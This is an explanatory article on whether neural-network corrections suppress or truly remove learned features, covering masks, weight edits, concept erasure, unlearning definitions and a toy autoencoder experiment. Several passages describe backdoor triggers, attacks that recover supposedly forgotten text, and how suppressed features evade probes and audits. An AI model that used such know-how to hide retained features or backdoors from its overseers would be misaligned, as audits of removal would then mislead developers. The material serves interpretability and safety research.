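# Suppressing versus removing a learned feature in neural networks

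## What suppressing, editing out and retraining away a feature mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training examples. In the process, the network comes to represent some properties of the data internally, though nobody specifies which. Such a property, or a piece of learned knowledge, is called a feature. Some features are unwanted, such as a stray mark that happens to predict the right answer, a private fact, or a tendency to behave badly under certain conditions. A developer who finds one can mask it while the model runs, edit the weights, or train the model again. All three methods can give the same outputs on a test set but leave different things inside the model, which is why suppression is distinguished from removal. A feature is suppressed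 if it no longer shows in the output but the model still represents it or can recover it, and removed if the model no longer holds it according to some stated test.

### A classifier that relies on band-aids

ISIC 2019 is a collection of photographs of skin lesions, each with a diagnosis. Some show a coloured band-aid next to the lesion, and all of these belong to the largest class, melanocytic nevus, a benign mole. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on the collection and found that it treated the band-aid as evidence for a benign mole. It might therefore mistake a melanoma next to a band-aid for a harmless mole. A feature like the band-aid, which predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task, is called an artifact. Artifacts can also cause the opposite error. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In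 Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a classifier that rated benign moles as more suspicious when there were skin markings beside them, and so correctly identified far fewer of them as benign.

The classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer gives a probability for each diagnosis. A layer's readout is the set of later weights that turn its activations into an output. To find how the network represents band-aids, Anders and colleagues collected one layer's activations for images with and without band-aids, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The direction along which the linear classifier separates them is a concept activation vector, or CAV. The linear classifier is a probe, a separate predictor trained to read a feature from a network's activations.

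They then measured reliance by using the CAV to push every image's activations at a late layer in the band-aid direction. The average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and that of a benign mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

Masking works on the activations. Write *a* for the activations of an image, *v* for the CAV scaled to length one, and *z* for the average activations of images without band-aids. The mask replaces *a* with

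*a′* = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*a* + *vv*ᵀ*z*.

The first term removes the part of *a* that lies along the band-aid direction, and the second adds the amount that a typical clean image would have. For example, if the layer had only two activations, the CAV pointed along the first, and the clean average was (1, 3), an image with activations (5, 2) would end up with (1, 2). The learned weights don't change, so removing the mask restores the original classifier. The method also assumes that every other concept lies in directions perpendicular to *v*, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

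A weight edit changes the stored parameters directly, without a training run, although someone still has to locate the feature first. The developer could change the weights that follow the layer so that the band-aid direction has no effect on their output, which in simple cases computes exactly what the mask computes. The developer could also delete the units that respond most to band-aids.

Training again can mean either continued training or retraining from scratch. In continued training, the developer makes further updates to the existing model. Anders and colleagues tried a version of this on ordinary photographs. To apply it to the band-aid, the developer would add the band-aid direction to the activations of randomly chosen images from every class during the extra training, without changing the labels. The band-aid would then no longer predict any class, and the readout would learn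 to ignore it. Anders and colleagues froze all layers up to the point of insertion, so those layers encode the artifact just as before. In retraining from scratch, the developer discards the images with band-aids and trains a new network from random weights. This takes more computation, and the new network loses whatever it could have learned about moles from those images.

Retraining from scratch means starting from random weights. The skin classifier started with weights from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so a developer who starts from those weights again and trains on cleaned skin images is not retraining from scratch. The new classifier may inherit detectors for coloured patches from the ImageNet network. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this problem with whole classes of images. They could restore the classes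 even in models that had been retrained without them from a pretrained starting point.

### Five claims a developer might make

Suppose the developer now reports that the band-aid problem is gone. That report could mean any of the following, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The output is silent: on the inputs tested, the feature makes no visible difference to what the model puts out.
2. The readout no longer uses the feature: even a change to its representation inside the model leaves the output as it was.
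3. Nobody can read the feature from a given layer: a probe on that layer's activations does no better than chance.
4. Nobody can recover the feature faster than a reference model, one that never learned it, would learn it.
5. The model is what it would have been had it never learned the feature.

A readout may still compute a feature when its output is silent. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows how this happens in a network small enough to trace. Each output is a score plus a fixed number, the bias, or zero if that sum is negative. If a feature contributes a score of 0.5 and the bias is −0.6, the output is zero, but the score still rises and falls with the feature. Restoring the old bias, a single number, brought back part of the detection. A more ordinary reason for a silent output is that the test set contains no band-aids. The masked skin classifier is silent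 because the mask blocks the band-aid signal; without the mask, its stored readout weights would respond as strongly as ever. It therefore matters whether a claim is about the stored weights or the whole system with the mask in place.

A feature can remain fully decodable one layer before a readout that does not use it. Continued training with frozen early layers leaves those layers' activations unchanged, so a probe that detected the band-aid there before the correction will detect it just as easily afterwards.

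A linear probe can miss a feature that is still present, because it can only draw a flat boundary. If two activations have the same sign when a band-aid is present and opposite signs when it is absent, no flat boundary separates the two cases, but a slightly more flexible predictor easily does. Samanta and colleagues state that a failed probe does not prove that a feature is absent, and more flexible predictors did detect leftover information in their networks. Even when a layer no longer shows a feature, the weights may make it easy to relearn. For example, a network may lose its band-aid detector but keep the detectors for bright colour and straight edges that the band-aid detector was built from, and a few updates could then rebuild the lost detector.

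Recovery alone proves little, however, because any capable network will learn to spot band-aids given enough examples, so a claim about recovery needs a reference model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of unlearning in language models, describe an attack that optimises the numerical form of the input until the model produces the supposedly forgotten text. The same method can also make a model produce text it has never seen, which an auditor without a reference model would mistake for text it had retained.

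Finally, a model may be slow to relearn a feature and still differ from one that never had it. The intervention may have damaged its ability to learn anything, or the feature's indirect effects may remain. A classifier with an easy shortcut needs to learn less about what malignant lesions look like, and masking the shortcut does not teach it the rest, which is why Anders and colleagues say their mask will not improve generalisation. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives an example from language models. A company trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces that it had no right to use, and later makes the model fail on the questions in that dataset. If the traces also taught the model to reason better in general, that gain remains.

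The five claims are ordered from least to most demanding, but a claim does not necessarily imply the ones before it. A skin classifier trained without a single band-aid image could well have a layer from which a probe can read "coloured patch next to the lesion". It would satisfy the most demanding claim and fail the one about probes. Similarly, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image generator trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because such models generalise beyond their data. So the score of the same probe on a reference model is often a better baseline than chance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise grades interpretability claims about a feature, from mere presence in the hidden representation up to an explanation of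 the computation, and holds that each claim needs a reference for the property in question.

### Artifacts, facts and dispositions

Which of the five claims a developer needs depends on what the unwanted feature is.

An artifact such as the band-aid is present in the photograph itself, so a network that processes colour will probably carry some trace of it through several layers. The trace is harmless as long as the diagnosis does not depend on it. For an artifact, the important claim is therefore that the readout no longer uses the feature, across the full range of images the classifier will be used on. Removing band-aids from every layer's encoding would be harder and unnecessary, and it could damage the network's handling of colours that do matter.

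A stored fact is different because the input does not contain it. The question "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" does not include the answer, Rantzau, so a model that gives the answer without looking it up must have drawn it from its weights. The problem is that the fact is in the weights, even if the model never states it unprompted. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines removal accordingly. For example, a model could be trained in a world where the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or in one where it dates from 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Formally, *I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the true answer, *θ* the trained weights, *U* the unlearning procedure and *I* the mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity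 carries about another. The definition is exact, but it compares possible worlds, and a developer with one trained model can examine only one of them.

A disposition is what a model tends to do unprompted or under some condition, whereas a capability is what it can do when someone makes it try. The simplest conditional disposition is a backdoor, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels, so that the network learns to give the attacker's label whenever the pattern appears. Anders and colleagues built one by adding a grey patch of three by three pixels to a tenth of the training images and relabelling those images "airplane". On photographs without the patch, the network behaves normally even before anyone corrects it. Normal output after a correction is therefore no evidence that the correction worked unless the test includes the trigger, and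 a developer who does not know the trigger cannot build such a test.

Dispositions also lack a clear boundary. Yoon and colleagues ask whether removing a model's ability to help with bomb-making means removing only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. That is a policy decision, and it changes the target. It also complicates the comparison with a model that never learned the feature, because someone has to decide which training data to leave out. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about broad skills such as knowing how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model can assemble from patterns across many harmless documents.

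The three kinds of target can also turn into one another. For example, a developer who tries to delete a fact may give the model a new disposition instead. A common way to make a language model forget is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training objective on the unwanted text to make that text less probable. Ren and colleagues conclude from several studies that this often teaches the model to answer badly when the forbidden topic appears. The model may then fail an ordinary question placed next to a forbidden one.

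### Where the definitions differ

Much of this work is called machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to make a trained model lose the influence of chosen data or knowledge. The forget set is the data whose influence the model should lose, and the retain set is the data whose influence it should keep. Researchers agree on few other terms.

Jang and colleagues define the terms by layer. Deletion means that the representations specific to a class are gone from all layers. Suppression means that intermediate layers still encode them but they don't show in the output. By this standard, the continued training used by Anders and colleagues, which freezes the early layers, is suppression. They call it unlearning, however, and reserve "suppresses" for their mask. The standard is strict and suits some targets better than others; a band-aid would almost never count as deleted, for the reasons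 above.

Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the knowledge or its training trace from the model. Suppression-intended methods restrict the output and accept that the model may still encode the knowledge. These categories don't correspond to the three operations, since weight edits appear in both. Subtracting the weight change produced by an earlier fine-tuning is classed as removal-intended, while cutting out the parameters associated with the forget set is classed as suppression-intended. A method's effect can also differ from its intent. They class gradient ascent as removal-intended but argue that in practice it suppresses.

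Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define a model as having unlearned a fact if it is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained on the same data without that fact. Obfuscation adds false or distracting facts, which draw probability away from the true answer but leave the original link in place. Suppose a question offers Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin as Wattenbach's birthplace, and the true answer is Rantzau. A model with no information should give each about a third, for an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of about 1.10. A model that has only learned to say "Berlin" might give 0.45 each to Berlin and Rantzau and 0.10 to Vienna, for an entropy of about 0.95. A questioner who rules out Berlin can then easily recover the true answer. Sun and colleagues therefore train the model towards equal probabilities, and they count a refusal to answer as a sign of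 success.

Others would classify that result differently. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for models that nobody can tell apart from one retrained without the forget set. They list refusal as a separate category of behaviour control, and they class methods that spread out a model's predictions as obfuscation, a label Sun and colleagues want to avoid for their method. Sun and colleagues also train with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and freezes the original weights. Ren and colleagues hold that a method that freezes the original weights cannot truly erase what those weights contain. The three papers also disagree about negative preference optimization, a gentler relative of gradient ascent. Ren and colleagues class it as removal-intended, Sun and colleagues as obfuscation, and Yoon and colleagues as output suppression.

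These disagreements matter in practice because people who use the word "removed" need different things. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control outputs. Bogen and colleagues associate removal with the effect of training data on a model's parameters, and suppression with the model's outputs. They note that a person's deletion request under European data protection law might have nothing to do with those outputs. A developer could therefore stop a model from outputting the person's data without fulfilling the request.

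## When a mask and a weight edit compute the same function

For the kind of mask that Anders and colleagues put on the skin classifier, there is a weight edit that gives exactly the same output for every image. The edit changes what the network stores, but that doesn't make it more thorough than the mask. If a developer says that the band-aid is no longer in the weights, this may be true of only a few numbers in one layer, while every earlier layer detects band-aids as well as before.

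### Folding the mask into the weights

As a function of one layer's activations, the mask on the skin classifier is

*h*(*a*) = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*a* + *vv*ᵀ*z*.

The function *h* sets the amount of band-aid signal, *v*ᵀ*a*, to the clean average, *v*ᵀ*z*. Anders and colleagues insert *h* into a neural network as an extra layer.

They explain the link to weights with logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies its inputs by weights *w*, adds a bias *b*, and turns the resulting score into a probability with the function σ. Their data are points in a plane. The two classes differ in height, and an artifact shifts some points of one class to the right. Training on these points tilts the decision boundary, although the classifier still gets every point right. With the mask in front, the classifier computes

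σ(*w*ᵀ*h*(*a*) + *b*) = σ(*w*ᵀ(*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*a* + *w*ᵀ*vv*ᵀ*z* + *b*).

This is another logistic regression, with new parameters:

*w′* = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*w* and *b′* = *b* + *w*ᵀ*vv*ᵀ*z*.

The new weights have no component along *v*. The masked band-aid signal is the same for every image, so it adds a constant to the score, which can be included in the bias. The clean reference *z* appears only in the bias, so changing it shifts the decision boundary without tilting it. Anders and colleagues use the clean average so that clean points keep their scores, and accept that the boundary then lies closer to one class than to the other.

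If the next layer has many outputs, each has its own *w* and *b*, and the same formulas apply to each. The formulas also extend to several artifacts. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) makes the CAVs the columns of a matrix *V* and replaces *vv*ᵀ with *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ, where the inverse corrects for CAVs that are not perpendicular to each other.

The mask can also go into the weights that come before it. Suppose the layer computes its activations as *a* = *Wu* + *c*, where *u* holds the activations of the layer below. Then

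*h*(*a*) = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*Wu* + (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*c* + *vv*ᵀ*z*,

so the developer can replace *W* with (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*W* and *c* with the two constant terms. The layer then never writes anything along *v* except the clean amount.

### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two activations. The first, the signal, measures some valid sign of a benign mole, and the second, the artifact, measures the band-aid. The readout has weight 1 on the signal, weight 2 on the artifact and a bias of 0, and a positive score means "benign". The direction *v* is the artifact axis, and the clean reference is 0.1.

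An image with activations (−0.5, 1.5) gets a score of −0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.5, so the band-aid outweighs the valid evidence. The mask changes the activations to (−0.5, 0.1), and the score drops to −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Folding the mask into the readout gives *w′* = (1, 0) and *b′* = 0.2, and the score is again −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The mask and the weight edit give the same score on every other image too. In both cases the layer still computes the artifact value of 1.5.

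The size of the correction depends on the reference. With a reference of 0.5, both routes would give a score of 0.5, and the same lesion would still count as benign.

Now suppose the artifact activation is the sum of two detectors one layer down, for bright colour (0.9) and straight edges (0.6). Folding the mask backwards sets the two weights from these detectors to the artifact activation to zero and adds a constant 0.1. The score is again −0.3. This time the layer no longer computes 1.5, and a probe on its artifact activation would detect nothing. However, the two detectors still respond to the band-aid, and the readout keeps its weight of 2, so setting the artifact activation back to 1.5 by hand restores the old score of 2.5.

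All three corrected classifiers produce the same outputs, so no test on images could tell them apart. But a developer could make different claims about their parts. The edited readout no longer uses the band-aid signal, even if someone increases it, whereas with the mask this holds only while the mask stays in place.

### How the corrected classifiers change under further training

Training also changes the three classifiers differently. Suppose the developer makes one update on the image above, with the label "benign" (1), logistic loss and a step size of 1. Each readout weight then grows by (1 − *p*) times the activation that reaches it, where *p* is the predicted probability of "benign". The score of −0.3 gives *p* = 0.43, so the factor is 0.57.

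In the edited readout, the artifact weight receives an activation of 1.5 and grows from 0 to 0.86. Behind the mask, it receives only 0.1 and grows by about 0.06, from 2 to 2.06. Since the masked value is 0.1 for every image, this small change only adds a constant bias to every score. The mask therefore protects against relearning along *v*, while the edited readout starts to relearn at once. In the original skin collection, every band-aid lies next to a benign mole, so each image with a band-aid would push the folded weight up again.

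The classifier with edits to the weights before the layer relearns even faster, because its readout kept the weight of 2, which doubles the update that reaches the artifact activation. The two zeroed weights grow to 1.03 and 0.69 in a single step. The table shows the result if the developer updates only the readout and the weights that feed the artifact activation. The last column gives the difference in score between the image and an otherwise identical one on which the colour and edge detectors give zero. In the original classifier, this difference was 3.0.

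| Correction | Artifact activation reaching the readout | Artifact weight in the readout | Band-aid's effect on the score after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Edited readout | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Edited weights before the layer | 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 |

A step size of 1 is large, and real networks need more than one update, but a small step would put the three in the same order.

The mask also has two weaknesses. First, it blocks only the direction *v*, so training can let the band-aid affect the score through another direction. If the developer also updates the weights from the colour and edge detectors to the *signal* activation, which start at zero in this example, the band-aid raises the score by about 0.5 after the same single step, with the mask still in place. Second, anyone who has the model's files can delete the mask. The readout's artifact weight is then 2.06, slightly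 larger than before the correction. Nobody can delete the folded edit this way, because the old weight of 2 is no longer stored. But the fold discards only one number for each output of the next layer. A saved copy of the old readout restores these numbers exactly, and training can begin to rebuild them, as the example shows.

### When folding is not exact

A mask can be folded into the weights exactly only if it sits next to a linear step. Many networks pass each layer's values through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A mask placed after the ReLU can be folded into the weights that follow, but generally not into those that come before. For example, if *v* points along the diagonal between two activations and the clean reference is zero, the mask turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). No choice of earlier weights can produce this result, because a ReLU cannot output −1. A mask placed before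 the ReLU can be folded into the earlier weights, but generally not into the later ones. Anders and colleagues say that their method carries over to neural networks because these are piecewise linear. This is true of the mask itself, but it does not guarantee that the mask can be folded into the weights on both sides.

A mask that acts on only some images cannot be folded exactly into the weights either, because the weights would have to equal *w* for some images and *w′* for others. Bareeva and colleagues propose such a mask, which switches on when the network predicts a suspect class or a detector finds the artifact.

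### What a linear guarantee covers

Even an exact projection removes only the direction it was given, and other directions may carry the same information. Bareeva and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. One remedy, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is to repeatedly train a linear classifier to detect the concept and project out its direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase each word's part of speech from one layer of the language model BERT. With 18 parts of speech and 20 rounds, INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

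LEACE needs so few dimensions because it only has to make the average activation the same for every value of the concept. Activations *linearly guard* a concept if no linear predictor of the concept does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as logistic loss or squared error. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the averages are equal. Equal averages are enough because replacing each activation with its group's average never increases a linear predictor's expected convex loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant. If the averages differ, a predictor can lower its loss by making its output depend slightly on the direction in which they differ. Eighteen groups have 17 independent differences between their averages, so LEACE needs 17 dimensions.

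For a concept that is either present or absent, let *δ* be the difference between the average activations with and without it. A linear edit *P* guards the concept if and only if *Pδ* = 0. The band-aid mask satisfies this only if *v* is parallel to *δ*. A CAV trained as a linear classifier need not be parallel to *δ*, because its direction also depends on how activations vary within each group. If it is not, a new linear probe on the same layer may still detect the band-aid after masking.

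Many edits satisfy *Pδ* = 0, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. With *μ* for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible), it is

*r*(*a*) = *a* − *δ* · *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − *μ*) / (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*).

The fraction measures the concept while accounting for correlations between activations, and the edit subtracts that amount along *δ*. The edit is a linear map plus a constant, so it folds into neighbouring weights just as the mask does. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that edits that delete the same direction all lead to the same predictions if a linear readout is retrained to its optimum without regularisation. The choice among these edits matters mainly when the readout is not retrained.

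The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear predictors. In the earlier example, two activations have matching signs only when a band-aid is present. If each activation is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, the average activations are (0, 0) both with and without a band-aid, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But two ReLU units in the next layer can compute the absolute value of *a*₁ + *a*₂, which is 2 with a band-aid and 0 without. A linear probe that fails at one layer may therefore succeed at the next. Belrose and colleagues erase a concept throughout a network by fitting a separate edit for each layer in order, after applying the earlier ones. They leave open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

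The averages are also equal only on the data used to compute the edit. A probe trained to its optimum and tested on those same data scores at chance by construction, so an auditor can't learn anything about new images from that score. As He and colleagues show, the squared difference between the averages on new data grows with the number of activations and shrinks as the fitting sample gets larger.

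Erasing a concept can still leave it detectable when it is correlated with the task, as an artifact always is with its label. A study by He and colleagues uses 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is a chest tube, a common treatment for one. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A useful score for collapsed lungs would therefore normally average higher for images with tubes, but LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. If the score is to stay useful, images with a tube must then score lower on average than images without one *within the same diagnosis*. When the score separates the diagnoses equally well with and without tubes, this offset is 0.77 times the difference in average score between the diagnoses. Given the diagnosis, a linear reader can use the offset to detect the tube.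 He and colleagues prove that, whenever task and concept are associated, no edit can hide the concept from linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the task. In their experiments, attackers could still detect the tubes within diagnoses after LEACE.

The same gap may explain an earlier result by Belrose and colleagues. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier then used to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted only the classifier and left the erasure in place, the difference rose to 0.158, restoring about two thirds of the lost bias, while accuracy improved by less than a percentage point. The measure compares women and men within a profession, so equal overall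 averages do not constrain it.

### The cost of sparing a nearby feature

Two edits can both prevent any linear classifier from recovering a feature and still do different amounts of damage. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between activations. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Some of the increase is unavoidable because predicting text depends on part of speech, but the extra loss under SAL suggests damage to other features.

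Damage of this kind is likely whenever features share directions. Anders and colleagues assumed that every other concept is perpendicular to *v*, the direction of the feature to remove, but Bareeva and colleagues found that this assumption fails in real classifiers. Samanta and colleagues calculate the resulting damage. Let *u* be the direction of a feature to keep, with *u* and *v* both of length one, and let *ρ* = *u*ᵀ*v* be the cosine of the angle between them. The ordinary projection *I* − *vv*ᵀ shrinks *u* to length √(1 − *ρ*²), so *u* keeps 87% of its length when *ρ* = 0.5 but only 14% when *ρ* = 0.99.

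A developer can avoid this loss with a different linear edit *P*, one that sends *v* to zero and leaves *u* exactly as it was. But such an edit has to stretch something else. Write *u* as *ρv* + √(1 − *ρ*²)*s*, where *s* has length one and is perpendicular to *v*. Since *P* deletes the first part and must still return the whole of *u*, it must turn *s* into *u*/√(1 − *ρ*²). The operator norm of *P*, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any activation vector, is therefore at least

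(1 − *ρ*²)^(−1/2).

For *ρ* = 0.5 the bound is about 1.15, so the amplification is mild. For *ρ* = 0.99 it is about 7.1, so noise or an unrelated feature that lies along *s* comes out about seven times as large. Samanta and colleagues give an edit that reaches the bound, *P* = *u*(*u* − *ρv*)ᵀ/(1 − *ρ*²). As written, it discards everything except *u*, but a developer can add back all the directions perpendicular to both *u* and *v* without raising the norm above the bound.

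An approximate edit does not help much when the overlap is large. If the edit removes *v* completely and never lengthens any vector, then at *ρ* = 0.99 it must displace *u* by at least 0.86 of its length. Folding the edit into the weights does not change this bound, since the folded weights compute the same function. The bound also does not account for co-occurrence. If two features tend to occur together, keeping all of one may preserve information about the other, whatever the angle between them.

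When *u* and *v* lie on the same line (*ρ* = ±1), the two requirements contradict each other, so no linear edit to the shared representation can remove one feature and leave the other intact.

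## A small network in which the hidden feature can be traced

Researchers don't know exactly how much of an unwanted feature is left in a real classifier after a correction, so they can't check whether a test gave the right answer. Samanta and colleagues therefore built a network small enough that they could calculate how much is left. They gave two of its features opposite directions on a single line, so no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

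### Sixteen features in four numbers

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. The input *x* has 16 values, one per feature. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An absent feature has the value zero. The encoder *E* turns the 16 values into four hidden values *h*, and the readout weights *U* and biases *b* turn these into 16 outputs:

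*h* = *Ex* and *x̂* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*).

Each feature adds its own column of *E*, multiplied by its strength, to the hidden values, so its contribution is easy to look up. For features A and B, Samanta and colleagues chose columns of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions. Together the two features add *e*(*x*_B − *x*_A), where *e* is B's column.

Two features can share a line like this because they are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the simplest case, where a single hidden value equals the first feature minus the second. One ReLU recovers the first feature from positive values, and another recovers the second from negative values. They fail only when both features are present, which happens for 1% of inputs if each is independently present a tenth of the time. Networks can also learn this arrangement in training. In *Toy Models of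 Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to store five features in two hidden values. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. In the larger autoencoder, this arrangement is not the usual outcome. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn freely, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs, and in 116 of 240 when the two never occurred together.

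Once the network could reconstruct its inputs, they silenced B by training further on the loss

*L* = average of [ (1/16) Σ(*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² + *x̂*_B² ].

The first term still rewards correct outputs, including B's. The second penalises any output for B, with 16 times the weight that B's output has in the first. If B has strength *t*, the loss is lowest when the output is *t*/17, which still depends on B. Dividing an optimal readout for B by 17 would therefore minimise the loss and leave the inputs ranked exactly as before. Training instead overshot this optimum and pushed almost all of B's outputs to zero.

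### Restoring a single bias

In the main experiment, the encoder stayed fixed while B was silenced, so the hidden values necessarily kept B. The open question was whether the silenced readout still held anything useful.

Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without B, counting ties as half, so it depends only on the order of the outputs and not on their size. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that tends to rank inputs the wrong way round scores below 0.5.

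Across 100 networks, the average AUROC after suppression was 0.505, since nearly all outputs were tied at zero. Samanta and colleagues then reset one number, B's bias, to its value from an earlier stage of training, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. The networks detected 35.5% of the inputs with B at a false-positive rate of 1.09%, using a threshold chosen on separate inputs to give a rate of about 1%. In 1,000 inputs, about 100 of which contain B, that means about 36 correct detections and 10 false alarms.

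The bias can do this because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative score. With the earlier contribution of 0.5 and bias of −0.6, the score is −0.1 with B and −0.6 without it, so both outputs are zero. As the bias increases, the score with B rises above zero first. Changing the bias adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change their order. The order must come from the readout weights, which still responded to B in all 100 networks.

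Recovery was incomplete, partly because A and B share a line. A alone at strength 0.3 gives the same hidden values as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. The other 14 features also interfere. In a matched set of 30 networks, the AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the bias was restored, so most of the ranking returned. The estimates of B's strength recovered less well.

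This kind of recovery does not require A and B to have opposite directions, since restoring the bias still gave an AUROC of 0.811 when they were perpendicular. Their shared line matters more for edits to the hidden values. Projecting out B's direction and applying LEACE each more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046 and 0.044 respectively. Training the readout to suppress B left the error on A unchanged. A developer who chose the method that added the least error on A would therefore have left B in the hidden values.

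The ReLU isn't necessary either. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't cut off all negative scores. Suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. Anyone who could read the small outputs precisely could detect B almost as well as before, without restoring anything.

### Why tests need inputs without the feature

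Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU on B's score with the absolute value, which makes negative scores positive instead of zero. B's output rose, but mostly on the wrong inputs. In the example above, B alone gives a score of −0.1, which becomes 0.1. A lowers the score, so A alone gives −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, which becomes 1.1. An empty input gives −0.6, which becomes 0.6.

The table compares the two interventions across the 100 networks. The errors are average squared errors in B's output.

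| Intervention | AUROC | Error when B is present | Error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (suppressed) | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

The two interventions look equally good on inputs with B. Inputs without B are needed to see that one intervention recovers a detector while the other produces large outputs almost everywhere. An AUROC of 0.159 is worse than guessing, although the scores still carry information about B, since reversing the ranking would give 0.841.

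One test on a small language-like model lacked this control. Samanta and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on sequences from a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and suppressed one token. Raising that token's bias increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They do not count this as recovery, because a higher bias always increases a token's probability, whatever the network has learned.

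Another useful control is to apply the same intervention in a direction unrelated to the feature. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) tries to restore unlearned shortcuts in image classifiers by changing activations along an estimated shortcut direction. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, this lowered accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 4.2 to 32.2 percentage points, depending on the strength of the change. Random directions lowered it by about 0.1 points or less, so general disruption cannot explain the effect.

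### When the encoder can change

The results were different when Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train during suppression. They used 30 networks in which A and B started out opposite, and varied the encoder's learning rate. At a hundredth of the readout's rate, the length of B's column fell from 0.2000 to 0.1623. At a tenth, it fell to 0.0126. When the two rates were equal, it fell to 0.0023, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden values fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

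B was undetectable by these two tests, but a more flexible probe, which combines 100 small decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. B's contribution was attenuated, meaning very weak but not zero.

A probe may be able to detect something so weak because the inputs are sparse. About a fifth of them (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21) contain none of the other 15 features. On these inputs, the hidden values are exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. Ranking the tiny non-zero values highest, ordinary values next and exact zeros last would alone give an AUROC of about 0.68. A linear probe cannot produce this ranking, because the tiny values lie between larger positive and negative ones.

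The trace left after suppression was fragile, as expected. Samanta and colleagues added random noise to the hidden values, a tenth as large as their typical size before suppression. The tree probe fell to 0.502, compared with 0.915 under the same noise before suppression. They present the noise as a stress test, not as a model of anything that happens naturally. The trace would hardly help a readout that has to work with noisy activations, but it refutes the claim that nobody can read B from the hidden layer.

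*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) warns that a flexible probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, and compares its score with its score on tasks that only the probe could have learned. This is less of a worry in the autoencoder because B is independent of every other feature. No probe can infer B from the rest of the input, so a probe can score clearly above chance on new inputs only if a trace of B is present. A probe on a skin classifier, by contrast, might infer the presence of a band-aid from colours and edges.

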